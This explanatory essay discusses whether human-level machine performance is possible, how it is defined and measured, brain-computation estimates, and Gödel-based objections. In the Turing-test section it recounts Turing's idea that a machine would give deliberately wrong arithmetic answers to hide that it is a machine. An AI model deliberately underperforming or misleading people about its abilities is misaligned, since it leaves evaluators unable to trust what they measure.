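# Human-level machine performance: whether anything bars it, whether it arrives gradually, and why its date is hard to forecast

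## What counts as human-level performance, and what would count as a barrier

Human-level machine performance is the point or period at which machines do the work of the human mind about as well as people do. Researchers have argued about it since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and three claims recur: that nothing in principle stops a machine from matching human performance, that the change will come gradually, with no single event to mark it, and that nobody can reliably say when it will come. Many researchers hold all three, but the claims are separate, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

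A machine can be possible long before anyone builds it. Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s. He had all the essential ideas, as the mathematician Alan Turing noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), but he never completed the machine, and working computers of that kind came about a century later. A gradual change can also be fast. Night turns into day with no sharp boundary, yet near the equator the whole change takes little more than an hour. An event may be close even if nobody can predict its date. A geologist cannot say when a fault will slip, for example, but it may slip soon. Abrupt events can also be predictable, as eclipses are.

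Someone can accept that machines will match people and still expect an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in capability caused by AI improving AI, rather than gradual progress. Someone who thinks human-level machine performance is impossible can still consider the claims about gradual arrival and forecasting as conditionals, for example by asking whether it would arrive on an identifiable day if it did come.

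### Which people, which tasks, on what terms

Human-level performance means doing a stated range of tasks as well as a stated group of people, regardless of how the system works internally. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with human-level performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how broad and how good. *The Turing Trap* (2022) avoids the term "human-level" because it wrongly implies that intelligence falls on a single dimension, perhaps with humans at the top. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone but can do almost nothing else. AI systems can do a broader range of tasks, but their profile is also jagged, with some abilities far above human level and others far below it.

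Whether a machine counts as human-level depends first on which people it is compared with. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder of "Levels of AGI". A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. They compare a machine's English prose, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A later DeepMind framework, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, instead uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice matters for a task such as translating a Portuguese contract into English. Most English-speaking adults cannot do this at all, so a machine with shaky Portuguese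 beats the median member of a representative sample, but to match the median skilled adult it would have to translate as well as a working translator.

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and place a system along the human distribution for each. A system above the median on all ten would be unlike the average person, because far fewer than half of people score that well on every faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) would. The true share is higher because people who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others. For the 99th percentile on all ten, the same calculation gives one person in a hundred billion billion, so a standard that requires human-level performance in every faculty can exceed the abilities of any actual person.

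*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by four academics at the University of California San Diego, concludes that large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text, which can converse, write and program) already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, their central argument is that no individual has perfect knowledge or can do every cognitive task, so neither should be a condition of general intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets both a modest target and a demanding one. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and his "full AGI" covers the entire human range, including creating new scientific theories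 and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

The range of tasks used to define human-level performance has narrowed over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions of AGI came to leave out physical tasks, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The usual defence of the narrower definitions is that intelligence doesn't require a body. Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. That seems right about intelligence, but a definition without physical tasks is less useful for judging whether machines can replace electricians.

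Morris and colleagues set the required number of tasks at "most" without fixing a percentage, though they expect it to be very high. They leave open which tasks count, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no set procedure governs how the levels or the choice of tests might change later. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more exact. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten cognitive domains, weights each at 10 percent and treats a total of 100 percent as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The total alone does not show that zero, which is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to train the system on the job.

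Small changes in how a question defines human-level performance can shift forecasts by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider only feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the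 instructions.

The phrase "more cheaply" makes price part of the standard. Speed can matter too, since a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. Tools are harder to account for. Developers surround a model with a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the model and harness together, though they admit that this awkwardly makes the same model count as more intelligent when its harness improves. A test of memory for historical events also no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues require that human participants get the same tools. Morris and colleagues would sometimes give people the tools they would otherwise use in practice, for example by comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern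 safety aids.

The same list should include how much help the system gets from people. A system that drafts a good contract alone demonstrates more ability than one that does so with a lawyer correcting it at every step.

### Performance, understanding and consciousness

None of these choices concerns what the machine understands or feels. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to know that anyone thinks is to be that person. He noted that in practice people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He granted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to explain it before judging what machines could do.

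Morris and colleagues also define AGI by capabilities rather than by the processes behind them. They set aside what the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, because scientists have no agreed way to test for one. This separation is useful because it shows when an argument about minds bears on performance, though critics may fairly object that it leaves out the most interesting question. Even if machines can never understand anything, that casts doubt on human-level performance only if the lack of understanding must lead to wrong answers or unfinished jobs. Some objections to machine intelligence include that further claim, while others would stand even if a machine did everything a person can do.

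### Two ways of fixing the target

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them both, ideally by teleprinter, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and it only has to fool the interrogator as often as he did. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place, and Turing counts the machine as playing well if an average interrogator has no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes.

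Typed answers keep voice, looks and strength out of the contest while allowing questions on almost anything. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would give it away. The game therefore rewards human failings as well as human abilities. Turing conceded that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose, but said this need not trouble anyone if a machine could win. Morris and colleagues have the opposite worry, that in practice the test often shows how easy it is to fool people.

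OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed a similar standard, the "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* traces this history and describes a reported clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that defined AGI as systems able to reach $100 billion in profits.

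"Highly autonomous" more or less settles whether a system may have help, but "most" could refer to jobs, hours or money, and "humans" could mean the average employee or the best in the trade. Plumbing is economically valuable, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, given that it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system earns nothing until someone deploys it, which law or custom may prevent. When machines take over a kind of work, it tends to get cheaper, so the work still left to people can make up a growing share of the total value, and the threshold may become harder to reach as machines improve. OpenAI now relies less on the term "AGI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new set of principles concerned less with a future AGI and more with the present.

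Winning Turing's game and doing most of the world's paid work are different standards, and machines could meet either one without the other. A chatbot that wins the game could still be hopeless at accounting, and machines that do most paid work could be identified within a minute because they add faster than a person can.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in his game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. What counts as an obstacle depends on which question someone is asking.

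A *barrier in principle* is a fact of logic, mathematics or physics that would stop every possible machine from doing something. For example, 31 dominoes can't cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Each domino covers one black square and one white, but the missing corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Another example is Turing's proof that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. But a barrier to *human-level* performance must stop every machine from doing something that people can do. People can't cover the board either, so a machine that fails to do so can still be at human level.

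Some problems are *intractable*, meaning that they are solvable in theory but need resources that grow too fast for any real computer. For example, a thief who tries one padlock setting every two seconds can try all 10,000 settings of a four-dial lock in under six hours, but a twelve-dial lock would take more than 60,000 years. If the dials give no hint as they turn, no cleverer method helps, because the thief learns only that each wrong setting is wrong.

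Other obstacles block only one way of doing a job. Such an obstacle is a *practical barrier*, a limit of cost, data, knowledge or method that someone might overcome. For example, a traveller who memorizes a phrasebook can ask the way to the station and then fail to understand the reply. Learning the language would help much more than a thicker phrasebook. Turing faced a practical barrier in computer storage. The Manchester computer of his day held about 165,000 binary digits, and he thought the imitation game would need about a billion, some 6,000 times as many. Engineers long ago built computers with that much storage.

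A bad method can make a problem look intractable. Twenty wedding guests can sit along a table in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 77 years to try them all. Hosts find a seating plan in an evening because they never consider most of the orders and accept a plan that avoids conflict. Anyone who argues that human-level performance takes too much computation therefore has to show that this is true of every method, and that the task requires an exact solution rather than one that is good enough.

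Only a barrier in principle would refute the first of the three claims, though a proof of intractability would be nearly as bad in practice. A practical barrier would delay human-level performance without making it impossible. The length of the delay is often unpredictable because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find a missing idea.

As of December 2026, AI systems have wide but uneven abilities. According to Johnson's account of the *Nature* comment, the best language models converse easily and solve problems at the level of an olympiad gold medallist or, in several fields, of someone with a doctorate. They also sometimes present false information as fact. Many systems learn only during training or from the material they are given, as Burnell and colleagues point out, whereas a new employee learns a job over months.

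## The case that nothing in principle stands in the way

Human brains already do everything that human-level performance requires, and as far as anyone can tell, they are made of ordinary matter that obeys ordinary physical laws. Most arguments that machines can match people start from this fact. The hard part is showing that people can build a machine that does the same.

### The argument from physics

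Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument from physics, but they describe it clearly. In condensed form, it runs:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. So a universal computer can simulate a human brain and reproduce its behaviour.

A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, except that its memory is limited. Few scientists doubt that the brain is a finite physical system, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2.

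The Church–Turing thesis is about calculation by rote, not premise 2, although people sometimes use it to defend that premise. It dates from 1936, when a "computer" was a person employed to do sums. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each wanted an exact account of what such a person could calculate by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes a rote or "effective" method as a finite list of exact instructions that reaches its result in a finite number of steps and that a person can carry out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. The thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, can carry out every such method.

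The thesis links an informal idea, calculation by rote, to a formal one, and Turing considered such claims "something between a theorem and a definition". But the evidence for the thesis is strong. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's, yet the two cover exactly the same functions.

That evidence is about clerks, though, and a brain may do things that no clerk could do by following instructions. Searle wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the brain. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Church's and Turing's arguments do not support this, because they were not about physical systems in general.

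In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) conjectured that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Premise 2 depends on this claim, which is called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. "Perfectly" means that some program would turn the computer into a black box that behaves just like the real system in every possible experiment. Deutsch also requires the computer to work "by finite means", so that only a finite part of it changes at each step, following a rule that someone could write down in full.

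An ordinary digital computer cannot meet this standard if classical physics is true. A pendulum can start its swing at any angle in a continuous range, which contains more values than a program has possible finite inputs, so some starting angles have no exact description that the computer could use. In response, Deutsch designed a universal quantum computer. He argued that it could meet the standard for every real finite system, given what physicists knew about the forces of nature. It would do some tasks faster than a Turing machine but would not compute any function that a Turing machine can't. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, according to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), though the time it needs grows exponentially.

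Philosophers often use a looser version of the principle, which drops "perfectly" and says that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. That should be enough for the brain, which is noisy and rarely responds in exactly the same way twice. Tiny errors might grow until the simulated person ordered tea where the original ordered coffee, but such differences wouldn't make the simulated person worse at their job.

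Both versions are conjectures, because mathematics alone cannot settle what physical systems do. Deutsch points out that even addition is computable only because the laws of physics happen to allow machines that add. An experiment could not confirm his principle directly either. If a system seemed to defy simulation, researchers would have to try infinitely many programs before they could conclude that none worked. Deutsch compares the principle to the third law of thermodynamics, which says that no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. No thermometer can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature slightly above it, so physicists judge the law by whether their well-tested theories agree with it. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view of a closely related claim, that no physical machine can compute more than a Turing machine can. In *Bounds on the rates of growth and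 convergence of all physical processes* (2024), he calls it unproven but the default hypothesis in computer science and physics. Whether it is true depends on what the laws of physics are.

Theorists have looked for exceptions. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave can start from conditions a computer can calculate and then behave in a way no computer can calculate, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. István Németi and colleagues have described a computer that would use gravity's effect on time to work out whether any given program will ever stop, which no Turing machine can do. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three physical versions of the thesis, of different strengths, and concludes that nobody knows which, if any, are true.

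The argument about the brain can survive such exceptions because it needs only one finite system to be open to simulation, and a strange wave or a computer near a black hole tells us little about neurons. The mathematician Roger Penrose, however, thinks the brain itself relies on physics that no computer can simulate. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical, but argue that nobody could obtain the equations and measurements that a simulation would need. Premise 2 means only that a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone could write it, just as a safe still has a combination if its owner died without writing it down.

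### Emulating the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers offers an argument that does include a claim about what people will be able to do. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and suggests reading "before long" as "within centuries". The emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
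3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

Each premise has well-known opponents. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that the brain is a machine. Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computer could emulate it. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block argued that an emulation might have no mind or intelligence.

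Chalmers replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. A proof that brains do something non-computable would therefore rule out computers but not every possible machine. Chalmers answers Searle and Block by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, which is also how human-level performance is measured. That leaves the possibility that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways that nobody can copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

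The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and the evidence on it is mixed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes large advances since 2008. Researchers have produced several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and computer models based on such diagrams reproduce some known circuit activity. The cost of mapping each neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first diagram, of a tiny worm, to about $100 for young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

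A wiring diagram is also not enough, because it shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how they behave. Nobody has yet recorded every electrical spike from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers also don't know which details an emulation has to include. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or it might also need hormones, individual proteins and the glial cells that surround neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. These obstacles make emulation look like a long project, possibly one that methods needing fewer resources will overtake, but none of them looks like a barrier in principle.

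The phrase "absent defeaters" is narrower than it sounds. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples are disinclination, disasters such as a nuclear war that could destroy the necessary industry, and active prevention such as a government ban on the research. Chalmers also mentions shortages of energy or money, but thinks that a lack of motivation, or a decision to stop, is the most likely defeater for the wider argument that machines will eventually far surpass people. A discovery that nobody can emulate a brain would not count as a defeater. It would make premise 2 false, so the argument's supporters cannot blame every disappointment on a defeater.

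### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's evolutionary argument avoids neuroscience altogether:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Nearly all biologists accept premise 1, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. Premise 2 rests on the idea that evolution has no foresight and proceeds through small variations, some of which survive, whereas engineers can plan, copy and quickly discard bad designs. If evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it much faster.

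Critics can reply that evolution had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years to work with, and may also have been extremely lucky. We cannot infer how lucky from our own existence, because even if intelligence evolved on only one habitable planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. So the human case shows that an unguided process can produce intelligence, but it is poor evidence that doing so is easy. Chalmers claims only that the argument makes a case on its face, and he lists enormous luck and a history too complex to duplicate among the ways to resist it. The claim that people could produce intelligence "before long" is much more doubtful than the claim that they could do it at all.

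### The computing power of a brain

A simulation might be possible but need more computing power than anyone could ever supply. The argument from physics can't rule this out, because it assumes unlimited time and memory. Estimates of the brain's computing power help to show how much would be needed.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two estimates of the brain's computing power. For the higher one, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower one, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computing a robot needs to detect edges as the human retina does and scaled the answer up to the whole brain. Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher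 one between 2015 and 2024.

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, later consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how much computation would match the human brain. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and another scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. A third sets an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, since erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the last looks at how much information the brain moves around. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match human performance, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. Carlsmith warns that the science is far from settled. The estimates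 are also of how much would be enough, and a program that works quite differently from a brain might need much less.

Bostrom's hardware forecast held up well. Carlsmith lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2020, which exceeded Bostrom's higher figure within the forecast period. Computing power has grown a great deal since then. *Largest AI Data Center*, which describes the methods of the research group Epoch AI, rates one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

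| Estimate for one human brain | Operations per second | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's, in Bostrom | 10¹⁴ | one twentieth of a chip |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | half a chip |
| Bostrom, higher figure | 10¹⁷ | about 50 |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10²¹ | about 500,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2026. One Epoch AI dataset puts it at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026, and another Epoch AI page puts it at nearly 1.5 million. Either figure is more than twice the highest requirement in the table.

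The comparison makes the machines look somewhat better than they are. The chip ratings are maximum speeds for low-precision arithmetic, and a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. Bostrom expected speed to be a tighter limit than memory, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain now run short of memory and connections between chips before they run short of processing power. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to label one picture.

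Still, these estimates make it hard to argue that human-level performance is intractable. The brain achieves it in real time on about 20 watts, so it cannot require an astronomical amount of physical resources. Raw processing power is probably no longer lacking. But Carlsmith repeatedly adds the condition "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and we can't judge that difficulty from a table of chips.

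### What neural networks can represent

Another argument concerns neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI. A neural network consists of simple units and adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. In a basic network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve, σ. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

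g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, A and C contain the weights, and b contains the constants. In 1989 the mathematician George Cybenko proved a universal approximation theorem for networks of this kind, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith give, σ can be any continuous curve that is not a polynomial. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small, some number of hidden units with some choice of weights keeps the difference between f(x) and g(x) below ε for every input in the set.

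For example, a neural network can approximate a day's temperatures by adding up blocks. A hidden unit with a steep S-shaped curve acts as a switch that turns on at a certain time. Adding a unit that turns on at nine o'clock and subtracting one that turns on at ten leaves a block one hour wide, and the weights set its height. Twenty-four of these blocks give a rough bar chart of the day, and 1,440 one-minute blocks follow the temperature much more closely.

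As an argument about human-level performance, the reasoning is:

1. Doing a cognitive task means turning inputs into suitable outputs, and some continuous function describes how.
2. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs.
3. So some neural network can do any cognitive task that a person can do.

Mathematicians have proved premise 2, so the argument depends on premise 1, which is less obvious than it looks. A good answer to "Should I take the job?" depends on who is asking and on everything they said before, so the input has to include all of that. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour follows any stable function.

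Even if premise 1 is true, the conclusion is weak, because the theorem shows that good weights exist without showing how to find them. Training usually starts with poor weights and adjusts them little by little to reduce errors on a set of examples. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this process will reach the good weights. It also doesn't set a reasonable limit on the size of the network. A grid of blocks that divides each input into ten ranges needs ten blocks for one input, 100 for two, and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical networks have to exploit patterns in the data to avoid this growth.

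A real system also has to guess the function f from a limited number of examples, whereas the theorem assumes that f is given. If a network learns a day's temperatures from hourly readings, infinitely many curves fit all 24 readings, including some that drop below freezing between two readings on a July afternoon.

Polynomials can also approximate any continuous curve on a bounded interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, so this ability alone is no reason to expect human-level performance from neural networks. The corresponding theorem for neural networks does answer one objection, that they are too simple to represent complicated behaviour. The reasons to expect much from them come from what training has achieved in practice.

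### Obstacles that have already fallen

That record supports a more informal argument:

1. Researchers have repeatedly overcome obstacles that held machines back.
2. The remaining obstacles are similar to the earlier ones.
3. So researchers will probably overcome them too.

*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, describes obstacles that AI researchers have already overcome. For decades computers struggled to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, until a neural network called AlexNet greatly improved on earlier systems in 2012. Go had too many possible moves for the methods that had beaten the world chess champion, but DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Early chatbots could say little, but by 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer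 questions and write passable news articles. Private investment in the field was also more than twenty times as large in 2025 as in 2012. The page describes further obstacles as possible and says only that researchers will "probably" overcome them, without estimating how long that would take.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, and past success is weak evidence for it. Engineers repeatedly broke speed records in cars, aircraft and rockets during the twentieth century, but none of those records was evidence that a spacecraft could travel faster than light. The limits they passed were practical barriers, while the speed of light is a barrier in principle. A list of obstacles that people have overcome also leaves out any that they haven't.

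The history of AI favours the optimists about whether human-level performance is possible, since each success refutes a specific claim about what machines cannot do. Someone who believes in a barrier in principle now has to place it somewhere beyond conversation, programming and olympiad mathematics, and explain why it lies there. Chalmers observed in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed. That record gives some reason for pessimism, but mainly about timing.

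### Possible by some method, at some price, on some date

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, accepts that machines can match people but doubts that current methods will get them there. In April 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said in London that "eventually, machines will surpass human intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024). In the same talk he called large language models a "dead end" for reaching human-level intelligence. Currin's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (2024) reports a similar view from his talk at Columbia University that October. LeCun favours systems that learn, partly from video, a "world model" that predicts the results of actions. His doubts about language models are consistent with his belief that machines can match people, because the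 physical and evolutionary arguments do not depend on language models, and the approximation theorem applies to the networks he prefers as well as those he criticizes.

Together, the arguments make a strong case that some machine could match human performance. The best evidence is the brain, a physical object that already performs at that level. But the arguments don't show which method would work. They suggest costs for only parts of the job, such as the chips to run a finished system, and nobody can yet estimate the cost of finding the software.

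These arguments do not establish a date either. Chalmers's "before long" allows for centuries, and he based his forecast mostly on the history of AI software rather than on the numbered premises. In 2010 he thought it would be surprising to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. Someone could accept every premise of the emulation argument and expect human-level AI in 2030 or in 2300.

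## The case that minds do something no program can do

The argument from physics fails if the human mind does something that no computer program can do. Lucas and Penrose thought mathematical insight was an example, Searle proposed understanding, and Dreyfus proposed the everyday skill that people use without being able to state its rules. These proposals matter for human-level performance only if a machine without these things would give worse answers or do worse work.

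### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose start from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions, or axioms, with rules for deriving other statements from them that are exact enough for a clerk to check any proof without understanding it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language.

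Gödel showed how to construct such a statement. For a formal system F, the construction goes roughly like this:

1. Give every symbol a number, so that every formula and every proof also has a number. If "0" is 1 and "=" is 2, for example, the formula "0 = 0" is 121.
2. Whether one number codes a proof of the formula with another number is now a question of arithmetic, much like whether one number divides another. F can therefore express facts about its own proofs.
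3. Write a formula with a blank in it that means "The formula with number __ has no proof in F".
4. Fill the blank with a description of the completed formula's own number. The result, G, means in effect "G has no proof in F".

Step 4 is possible even in English, though it sounds circular, as this sentence shows: "has no proof when written after its own quotation" has no proof when written after its own quotation. It describes how to write a sentence, and anyone who follows the description ends up with the original sentence.

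Suppose F proves G. F can check that proof, so it can also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F, and since that is what G means, G is true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

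1. A machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so everything it can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

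An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that makes a new machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that adds Gödel sentences automatically must follow some rule, and the system that includes this rule has yet another Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a specific machine and he then finds a sentence that machine can't prove. The sentence can be different for each machine, just as every number has a larger one even though no number is larger than all the others.

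The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* concludes that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. This holds only in his narrow sense of "machine", because he thought that a sufficiently complicated device might stop being predictable from its parts and develop a mind of its own, and he would no longer call such a device a machine. He also accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and that the question they fail is trivial. One difference was enough to refute a theory of the mind, but it would hardly matter to a firm deciding whether to use a machine for its accounting.

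Turing had already answered a similar argument in 1950, one that started from his own proof that every digital computer fails on some yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular machine will ever answer "Yes". He replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outwits one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas had a good reply to this last point, since a theory that the mind is a machine must be about one particular machine. But he also needed to show that people are exempt from such limits, and the critics' strongest objections are to that claim.

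Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the formal system F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true. As Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, F can prove this conditional itself. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms about whole numbers, but a system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain. Nobody could look through billions of connections between neurons and see that they would never lead to a contradiction.

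The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas sane people won't assert just anything. He thought people could reasonably affirm their own consistency on informal grounds, and could also resolve to remove any contradictions they found. But people can resolve to correct their mistakes without knowing that none remain. Lucas himself mentions that the common-sense theory of sets, which had seemed obvious, turned out to be contradictory.

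People also have sentences that they cannot consistently assert. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an example along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, and nobody would conclude from this that he is less intelligent than his readers.

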